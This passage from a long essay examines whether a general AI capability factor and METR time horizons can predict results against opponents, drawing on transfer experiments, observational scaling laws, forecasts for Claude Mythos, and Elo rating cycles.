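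The second component must have weights of both signs because it has to be uncorrelated with the first, whose weights are all positive. The negative weights therefore do not mean that skill at office work harms mathematics. A model with high Claudiness is better at agentic tasks, which take many actions, and worse at vision and mathematics than its general level would suggest.

Burnham treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only just larger than chance would produce. Epoch's way of filling in missing scores could also exaggerate how similar Claude models are to each other, because the models most similar to a Claude model would often be other Claude models. A component this small could also appear in the deep world if developers added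 a little specialisation to a large general ability.

Krakauer also found that after he removed the first component from his five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he interprets as trade-offs between skills. But an average near this value can arise without trade-offs, because removing the first component from any five equally correlated benchmarks leaves a correlation of exactly −0.25 between each pair. Two pairs still had positive correlations, with competition mathematics and graduate-level science at 0.59 and school mathematics and programming at 0.53. This suggests two narrower groups of skills beneath the general factor, although the evidence comes from only 19 models.

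A later extension of the ECI estimates four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability, and performance on older question-answering tests. It includes groups of people alongside the models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. Each benchmark's expected score depends on a weighted sum of the four abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

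This version predicts left-out scores much better than a single index does, but only 6% of the table of scores is filled. Repeated runs agreed on the axes only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The exact axes are therefore uncertain, but there is good reason to add them, because a factor that ranks models well relative to one another doesn't necessarily put people on the same scale, and many of the models' opponents will be people.

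### Three explanations from research on human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, $g$, was the cause. Later theories explain the same correlations without a common cause.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample from a large pool of elementary abilities, which he called bonds. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes it, every bond is equally likely to be part of any test, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 independent bonds and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests then share about 36 bonds, so their correlation is about 36/60 = 0.6.

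If tests $i$ and $j$ instead use shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the bonds, their expected correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

A one-factor model also makes each correlation the product of two loadings. Factor analysis would therefore yield a single factor with loadings of $\sqrt{p_i}$ and $\sqrt{p_j}$, although no bond is more general than any other. AI benchmarks have many potential bonds in common, since almost all require a model to read instructions, keep track of a long text and answer in the right format.

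van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare both theories with a third, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more arguments, for instance, and following arguments teaches new words. In their model, growth stops when each ability reaches the level

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

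where $K_i$ is the level that ability $i$ would reach alone and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ adds to it. Take two abilities that each add 0.3 of their own level to the other. Solving the two equations gives $x_1 = (K_1 + 0.3K_2)/0.91$, and the same for $x_2$ with the two $K$s swapped. Even if $K_1$ and $K_2$ are completely independent, the finished abilities correlate at 0.6/1.09, or 0.55.

Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances, so no analysis of a single table of test scores could distinguish them. After a century of research, there is still no agreement on what $g$ is, which is a difficulty for the one-factor theory. Critics of Thomson's theory say that some very narrow tests are strongly related to the general factor, which is odd if those tests use few bonds.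 A critic of mutualism argues that the general factor is already stable at age three, before abilities have had much time to reinforce each other, though proponents of mutualism dispute this.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than the theory of a single $g$, although the study was observational.

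A general factor can be a cause or just a summary. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the first to temperature, which causes the readings on a set of thermometers, and the second to an economic index, which summarises many prices or profits and causes none of them. An experiment can help to distinguish the two. Warming the room raises the reading on every thermometer, while holding a match to one thermometer raises only that reading. Psychologists can rarely run a similar experiment on a person's abilities, but AI researchers can train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change.

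### What happens when researchers train one skill

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Gains would stay in the trained domain if abilities were entirely separate, and would appear in every domain if there were only one ability to improve.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments included a simulated web shop, a household and a search engine. The larger model gained 41 percentage points on average in the environment it trained in and about 3 in the others. Training sometimes lowered scores in other environments, as when the larger model's web shop score fell from 29% to 10% after it trained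 in BabyAI, a simple grid world.

Transfer this small could create only a weak general factor. Suppose developers train ten skills by independent amounts, and every point gained in one skill adds $t$ points to each of the others. The correlation between any two skills is then

$$r = \frac{2t + 8t^2}{1 + 9t^2}$$

The $2t$ comes from transfer between the two skills, and the $8t^2$ from transfer to both from the other eight. The results for Xi and colleagues' larger model imply that $t$ is about 0.08, which gives a correlation of 0.2. A correlation of 0.73, the median between benchmarks in Epoch's data, would require a $t$ of about 0.30. The correlations between real benchmarks therefore probably have another source, such as a general ability that narrow training does not improve, or developers training many skills together.

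*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found in early experiments that as training continued, scores rose in the training environment but fell in unfamiliar ones. How much performance a model kept in unfamiliar environments depended on the training environment, but not mainly on how similar it looked to the test. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared a model for a simulated science laboratory better than training on a household simulator did, even though the household tasks looked more like laboratory work. The environments that helped most required models to pick out relevant details from a lot of information and to plan many steps ahead. This fits Thomson's idea well, because tasks about different subjects can use the same bonds.

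Training on several environments seems to help more. In *LatentGym* (2026), models trained on three environments improved their total reward in a fourth, unseen one by 14% on average.

Transfer between school-like subjects is larger but uneven. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a base model (one with no instruction training) on mathematics problems. Its score on the mathematics test MATH500 rose from 56% to 76% and its average on logic puzzles rose from 9% to 24%, but its coding average fell from 67% to 61%. Training the base model on one type of logic puzzle instead raised its MATH500 score from 56% to 68%.

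Training the base model on code lowered most of its scores in other subjects, whereas a version that had already learned to follow instructions mostly improved. Li, Pan and colleagues found that the base model had picked up the rigid layout of the code data, so it often answered other questions in the wrong format. Some apparent transfer between subjects, good or bad, therefore reflects how models present their answers.

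Mathematics benefits from almost any training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a small model gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four subjects it trained on, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly by training on them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly found that rewarding good open-ended conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but rewarding answers that a program could check did much less for conversation.

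One likely reason is that the model already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and almost any further training helps it use that knowledge. If so, a gain in mathematics is weak evidence of a single ability, because mathematics is unusually easy to improve. The asymmetry also makes it risky to assume that if training on another skill improves mathematics, training on mathematics will improve that skill.

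Some experiments train models against opponents. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games in general improved algebra performance by 21.8%, even though the models remained poor at the games. *SPIRAL* (2025) had models play three two-player games against themselves and tested them on mathematics and science. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded those three games into 29 families of placement, betting and negotiation games, most of them written by a language model. A small model first learned from a larger one's play and then played against itself. Its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9.

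But most of that gain came from the larger model. Learning from its play brought the average to 62.5, while learning from its answers to ordinary reasoning problems brought it to 60.8. The games therefore added about two points at this stage, and self-play later added 2.4 more. Transfer grew with the number of game families. These experiments show that skill from contests can carry over a little to benchmarks, but forecasting performance against opponents from task horizons would require transfer in the opposite direction, from benchmarks to contests.

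Developers of larger models report both broad transfer and its limits. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on about 120,000 coding environments also improved performance in mathematics, general reasoning and other agentic tasks. But it also describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. To avoid this, the developers trained a separate teacher model for each domain, then had a single student learn from all of them. The student matched or beat the best teacher on most benchmarks, but scored 6 points lower than the best teacher on web browsing.

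*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives similar evidence. Reinforcement learning on coding and search alone did not improve the model's scores on tests with unfamiliar tools, but training on a varied set of invented tasks did. The developers had an AI agent build 1,827 environments for these tasks. If performance on every task depended on one ability that any training could raise, they would not have needed so many.

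### The case for a deep ability

A defender of the deep view can reply that nearly all of these experiments start after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A model's general ability might come mostly from that stage. Reinforcement learning on a few tasks would then be like coaching for a particular exam. If a coached pupil's gains didn't carry over to other subjects, that would be little reason to doubt that a general ability explains why uncoached pupils' scores correlate across subjects. Most of the experiments also used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading models and may transfer less.

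Pretraining seems to raise many abilities together. Larger models have higher levels of the general factor, and a developer can make a model larger without working on each skill separately. There is also some evidence that improving one ability improves others. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, controlling for each model's base model. It found that general problem-solving improved instruction-following, which in turn improved mathematics. But this result depends on assumptions about how abilities combine to produce scores, and the data came from a leaderboard, not an experiment.

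The contingent view can also explain the benefits of pretraining. Web text contains examples of mathematics, programming, law and thousands of other subjects, so a model that learns more from it could be picking up many separate skills at once. If so, skills that are rare in the text would improve more slowly.

The shared factor more plausibly reflects a mixture than either one ability or many separate ones. Training one skill often helps others, which rules out completely separate abilities, but it sometimes harms them, which would be strange if there were only one ability. Models seem to get a substantial common ability from pretraining, while developers have to train many specific skills. If so, an untrained skill would improve with general capability to the extent that it overlaps with what models already learn. Against an opponent, general progress should therefore help with planning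 and calculation, which developers train heavily, but it might do little for bluffing.

Burnham suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. Scores that still followed the general factor would support the deep view. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Contests against opponents seem like good candidates for such a test, but researchers already train models on betting and negotiation games, and a developer that did the same might not announce it. Burnham also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would make models' abilities look more uneven than they are.

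## Can the factor predict results it was not computed from, including time horizons?

A factor computed from benchmark scores will usually describe those scores fairly well. If it measures something general, it should also predict results it was not computed from, such as a stronger model's score on a new task. Time horizons are the most important such result here, because the argument that task horizons predict performance against opponents assumes that horizons follow the factor.

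### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a curve that relates a model's performance to the resources used to build it, usually training compute, the number of calculations used in training. Developers normally find one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which few researchers can afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses models that other people had already released. These models are hard to compare by compute alone, because some developers get much more capability than others from the same amount. An observational scaling law therefore predicts a model's score on a new task from its scores on existing benchmarks.

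Ruan and colleagues first collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at different sizes. In a PCA of the scores, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component has positive weights on every benchmark, so it is a version of the general capability factor. The second and third components mainly distinguish models that are good at mathematics or programming from models that are good at common-sense questions.

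They then found that, within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which accounted for more than 90% of the component's variation (an R² above 0.9). But ten times as much compute raised the component by 0.52 among the Llama-2 models and by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family. Compute therefore predicts capability well within a family but badly across families. The components put every model on the same scale, and researchers can calculate them even for commercial models whose developers keep training compute secret.

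The last step is to fit a logistic curve for the new task:

$$a_m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_1 S_{m,1} + \beta_2 S_{m,2} + \beta_3 S_{m,3})}}$$

Here $a_m$ is the accuracy of model $m$, and the three $S$ terms are its levels on the three components. $\alpha$ reflects how easy the task is, and each $\beta$ reflects how much its component matters for the task. Only four numbers have to be fitted, so a few dozen weak models can supply enough data.

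To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had said showed "emergent" abilities, meaning that small models fail almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by fitting only to models with at most a quarter of that compute and leaving school mathematics out of the components. The table shows the square root of the average squared error on the larger models, in percentage points of accuracy.

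| Task | Error when predicting from components | Error when predicting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The predictions held. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that did not yet exist.

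Agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many rounds, are closer to what METR measures. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of them, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top tenth of models on each. The typical error was about 1.5 percentage points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard, even though the held-out models scored well above those used for fitting. But there were only three held-out scores, two from GPT-4 and one from Claude 2, so the accuracy on AgentBench could be partly luck. The programming test HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas.

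The method has not been tested as well on the kind of model that now leads. Ruan and colleagues say their study mostly did not cover fine-tuning or heavy use of compute at answer time, and developers have since come to depend on both. They also did not account for the possibility that benchmark questions had leaked into training data. Kearns's later alternative to the PCA step did not clearly improve on it.

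An observational scaling law also needs some results on the new task before it can predict others. For example, predicting how well a stronger model will play poker requires running a few dozen models at poker and fitting the four numbers, because the components alone aren't enough to work out how much each one matters for poker. Benchmark scores can therefore extend a trend in contest results, but only after some contests have been run.

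### From a capability score to a time horizon

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on time horizons. They took the models for which METR had published a horizon, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line between the capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon. On the remaining models, the line accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. The formula, with $C$ for capability and the horizon in minutes, is

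$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

This test used the time horizons only after the capability scores were final, so the agreement between them is not circular. The two measures still overlap somewhat in content, because several of the benchmarks test software skills.

Single benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less well than the combined score did. Only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a value that high could easily occur by chance. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon, even though fixing bugs in real software looks more like METR's tasks than GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions do. That result may be due to chance, since there were so few models, but it suggests that the combined score predicts better because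 it averages out the quirks of individual tests.

Epoch's rule that the horizon doubled with every 5 ECI points agrees with this formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 130 and 150 on Epoch's index and 1.81 and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, so a gap of 20 points corresponds to 0.84 units. The horizon doubles whenever $C$ rises by $\ln 2 / 3.69$, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 points. Ho and colleagues also estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By the formula, horizons would then double about every four months, with a range of 3.4 to 5 months.

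An R² of 0.85 does not show how far off a prediction for one model might be. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists horizons from METR's enlarged task suite, and the next table compares some of them with the formula's predictions for the same models. A few of the models may have run with different reasoning settings in the two sources.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | Horizon from METR's tasks |
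|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 4 min |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 min | 7 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 min | 21 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 100 min |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 120 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 203 min |

The formula's predictions are within about 20% of the measured horizon for every OpenAI model in the table. But it underestimates the horizons of all three Claude models, and Opus 4's is 2.3 times as long as predicted. Opus 4 has slightly lower general capability than o1, but its horizon is more than twice as long. This matches the pattern that Burnham called Claudiness. Part of the difference may come from METR's change of tasks, since Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to horizons from the original suite. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 2 hours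 17 minutes to 3.4 hours when the tasks changed.

An error of a factor of two hardly matters when comparing models released years apart. GPT-5's horizon is about 50 times GPT-4's, for example, and the formula reproduces that difference. But the same error can easily reverse the order of two models released at about the same time.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By the 5-point rule, Astra's horizon should be about 1.3 times as long as Fable's. But Fable leads 167 to 164 on a version of the index that uses only software benchmarks, and the same rule would make its horizon 1.5 times as long as Astra's. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the software score may predict horizons better, although the rule was never meant for it. If general capability scores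 can't predict which of two leading models has the longer horizon, they are unlikely to predict which would win a close contest.

### A forecast for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, before METR had released a time horizon for it. The same day, Donahue published a forecast that Mythos would have a horizon of about 16 hours, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, the leader at the time.

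Donahue used 19 models that had both a METR horizon and a capability score computed by Ho and colleagues' method. The scores came almost entirely from results that developers reported for their own models, so they are on a different scale from Epoch's public index. The forecast relied on the 14 models released since o1, OpenAI's first full release of a model that reasons at length before answering. When Donahue left out each of these 14 in turn and predicted it from the others, the median error was 9%, compared with 22% for all 19 models.

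Those errors are for models inside or near the range of the data. Mythos scored 186.6, almost ten points above Opus 4.6, so its predicted horizon depends more on the shape of the curve. Using all 19 models, a straight line predicted a horizon of 15.9 hours, a quadratic curve 27.1 and a cubic curve 7.7, although all three fitted the existing horizons well. Predictions from single benchmarks had a median of 10.5 hours. Donahue also warns that developers tend to report slightly higher scores than outside testers find, and that the method had already underestimated Opus 4.6 by about a quarter.

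*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used a similar method but produced a very different forecast. It took scores from a chart Anthropic had published of its own version of the ECI, computed with additional internal benchmarks, and fitted a straight line relating them to log horizons, with an R² above 0.99. The line predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos. Donahue's preferred fit had an R² of 0.977, so both lines fit past models almost perfectly, but their forecasts for Mythos differed by a factor of 2.5.

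METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours). The interval is too wide to single out Donahue's forecast, which appears to match the estimate exactly. It also includes the rival forecast of 40 hours, the forecasts from all of Donahue's alternative curves except the cubic, and even 12 hours, which would mean no improvement over Opus 4.6. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about ten months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. The result does rule out some large failures, such as a two-hour horizon, which would have cast serious doubt on the relation between benchmarks and horizons.

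The interval is wide because METR had almost no tasks left that were hard enough. The longest took people 30 hours, and very few took more than 16. The same shortage had already affected the estimate for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains the whole interval for Mythos. So the intervals alone can't show that Mythos was better, though comparing the two models task by task might. Horizons at 80% reliability would have been a fairer test, because they are shorter and easier to measure. Donahue's straight line predicted an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours, and the rival forecast was 5.5 hours.

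### How the statistical model affects the estimates

More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but the estimates also depend on the curve that METR fits to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian compared several alternatives. The simplest uses the same slope for how steeply success falls with task length in every AI model, whereas METR's original method fits a separate slope for each. Another replaces the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The most elaborate also gives each task its own difficulty and allows related tasks to be unusually easy or hard as a group.

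To compare the methods, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each method to four groups, and used it to predict successes in the fifth. Giving every AI model the same slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The two methods with a flexible curve beat the same-slope method on all 12.

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all the methods give nearly the same estimates. The choice of curve therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part. It would still affect a forecast that extends a line through all the points, because the middle of the line would move.

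Repeated runs of the same task add less information than one might expect. METR usually has a model attempt each task six times. If the attempts were independent given the task's length, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so six attempts at one 20-hour task are much less informative than single attempts at six different 20-hour tasks. The shortage of long tasks is therefore worse than it appears from the number of runs.

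Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from the tasks it solved, without converting it into human time. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published log horizons with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons achieved. In practice, METR's horizon is very nearly an ability score for software tasks, expressed in units of time.

That helps explain why the ECI predicts horizons so well. Both summarize how many difficult tasks a model can do, so they correlate much as two broad benchmarks do. Their agreement is good evidence that software ability rises with the general capability factor, but weaker evidence about hours of human work. A forecast that a model will soon do "month-long" tasks also depends on difficulty continuing to rise with human time as it has so far. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must, because longer tasks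 do not exist yet and could be unusually easy or hard for their length.

The conversion already works poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time was a weak predictor of whether models would succeed at understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same for a wide range of paid work. The conversion seems to work better for mathematical puzzles. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to puzzles that people solve by writing programs, and compared the results with those from a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two approaches ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the horizons depended on which people supplied the times, which puzzles were included and how often each model had attempted them.

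### Week-long tasks and weak judgment

In November 2026, METR replaced the suite that Mythos had outgrown. The update by Kinniment and colleagues includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimated rather than measured, so "a week" is less certain than the 20-minute and two-hour horizons of earlier models.

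The update provides a better check on the ECI than Mythos did, because the prediction extends further ahead. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 3.4 hours, and Astra's ECI is 16 points higher. Astra's horizon should therefore be about 31 hours at 5 points per doubling, or about 40 hours, a normal working week, at the 4.5 points implied by Ho and colleagues' formula. So a relation found in 2025 still held approximately after horizons had grown about tenfold. The check is crude because it uses one model and a round number, but the prediction could easily have been wrong by much more.

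Extending the old trend in horizons did worse. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by November the leading models were near the top of Cotra's range. Growth was still exponential, but it was faster than the long-run trend, so extending that trend gave too low a horizon for the end of the year.

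METR also added tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. In one, a model designs a new evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff score the result. The staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

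There are signs that models' judgment is improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. There are still too few judgment tasks to tell how fast this kind of skill is growing, or whether it follows the same trend but lags behind.

A likely cause is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check an answer immediately, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to become clear, as with choosing a direction for research. Contests with opponents include both kinds of task. A game of poker has a definite result that a program can record, so developers could train models on millions of games. In a negotiation, it may take years to learn whether a diplomat gave away too much. METR's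 judgment results therefore give much more reason to doubt forecasts about negotiation than forecasts about poker.

Horizons in everyday work inside AI companies also seem to be shorter than the measured ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used the ECI to estimate models' horizons at 80% reliability and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. The estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. In Faisal's account of the same figures, the internal horizons are about 16 and 9 minutes, so the ECI would have predicted roughly 9 and 6 hours.

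Some of this gap could come from who was timed. METR's outside contractors were much slower than the people who maintained the code, so if the companies based task times on their own experienced staff, that alone would shorten the horizons a great deal. Real work also comes with unclear instructions and no automatic scoring. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This evidence covers only four months, but it suggests that the trend overestimates the rate of progress on real work as well as its level, so a forecaster could not correct for the gap just by subtracting about a year and a half of progress.

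Epoch's own staff found a similar limit. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest ECI scores of any model. Their higher scores may still mean that they are better at this work than the other four, but the scores did not show how far they fell short of a competent person.

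## Can one number describe strength against an opponent?

The general capability factor gives each model one number. It can fully predict results against opponents only if some single number per player is enough to describe those results. Chess organisations have rated players with single numbers for decades, and mathematicians know fairly precisely when this works.

### How ratings predict results

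The Bradley-Terry model gives every player a rating $r$. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the log-odds of a win for A, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to A's chance of losing. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings, which chess and Go players use, apply the same model on a different scale. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance, and a gap of 100 means 64%.

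After each game, the Elo system adjusts both players' ratings in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. With a typical multiplier of 32, a player with a 91% chance of winning gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a loss.

An opponent's rating can rise, unlike a benchmark's difficulty in the ECI. Suppose an AI attacker succeeds in 30% of its attempts to break into a network, which puts it 147 Elo points below the defender. If better models add 200 points a year to both sides, the success rate stays at 30% however fast time horizons grow. If the defender gains only 150 points a year, the attacker closes the gap by 50 points a year, and its success rate reaches 50% after about three years.

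A forecast of win rates therefore needs a trend for each side's strength. People working without AI improve slowly, so almost all of AI's progress should show up in contests against them.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, each with log-odds of 1. Each player then wins 73% of games against one opponent and 27% against the other, so all three get the same rating. The model therefore predicts 50% for every match and is wrong by 23 percentage points. Playing more games would not help, because no other ratings would fit the results better.

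Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for ratings to work. If $\ell_{AB}$ is the log-odds that A beats B, then for every three players,

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

Ratings always satisfy this because $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$ cancels to zero. In the example, the sum is 3.

Most real contests probably fall between a perfect ranking and a pure cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues split any complete table of log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and ratings can capture only the transitive part. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against everyone in the table, counting itself as zero, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. Suppose the log-odds are 2 that A beats B, 2 that B beats C, and only 1 that A beats C. The ratings are then 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

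| Match | True log-odds | Log-odds from ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A against C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The ratings put the players in the right order but get the probabilities wrong. For example, they give A an 88% chance of beating C when the true figure is 73%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often like this, with a consistent ranking but log-odds that are not additive. If so, one number could still predict which of two models usually wins, even if it was poor at predicting how often.

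Large groups of players leave a lot of room for cycles. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) gives the number of independent quantities in the rating part and the cyclic part. Twenty players have 190 possible pairings but only 19 independent ratings, since adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the differences between them. The other 171 quantities belong to the cyclic part. They could all be close to zero, and we need actual results to find out.

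In some real contests, one number per player cannot describe who tends to beat whom. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight programs that play the board game Go, which were seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle, in which each tended to beat one of the other two and lose to the other. One of the three was a version of AlphaGo that used only a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another was a version that used only a policy network, which suggests moves.

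| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extended rating system in which each player $i$ also has a position $(x_i, y_i)$ on a plane:

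$$\ell_{ij} = r_i - r_j + (x_i y_j - y_i x_j)$$

The added term favours player $i$ against anyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it around the centre. In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves would be evenly spaced around a circle. Extra numbers always make known results easier to fit, so the better fit is partly automatic, but Elo does pick the wrong favourites, which is a real failure. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley-Terry model also fitted poorly. It adds that cycles are hard to test for in most real data, because most pairs of players have never met.

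Cycles also make ratings depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose someone adds hundreds of copies of B to the first example. Nearly all of A's and C's games are now against B. A beats B with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with the same odds, so A's rating ends up 2 above C's. The model then gives A an 88% chance of beating C, though C still wins 73% of their games. The website where volunteers train KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, rates new versions against a variety of older ones "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". It warns that the ratings may still be slightly inflated because KataGo only plays itself.

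Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same mathematics to benchmarks by treating each task as a player whose rating is its difficulty. The cyclic part then contains every case where a model does better or worse on a task than its average skill implies. One example is the pattern Burnham called Claudiness, in which Claude models do unusually well at office work and unusually badly at vision. Contests add another source of such mismatches, because a model's weaknesses matter more when its opponent is strong in the same areas.

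### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

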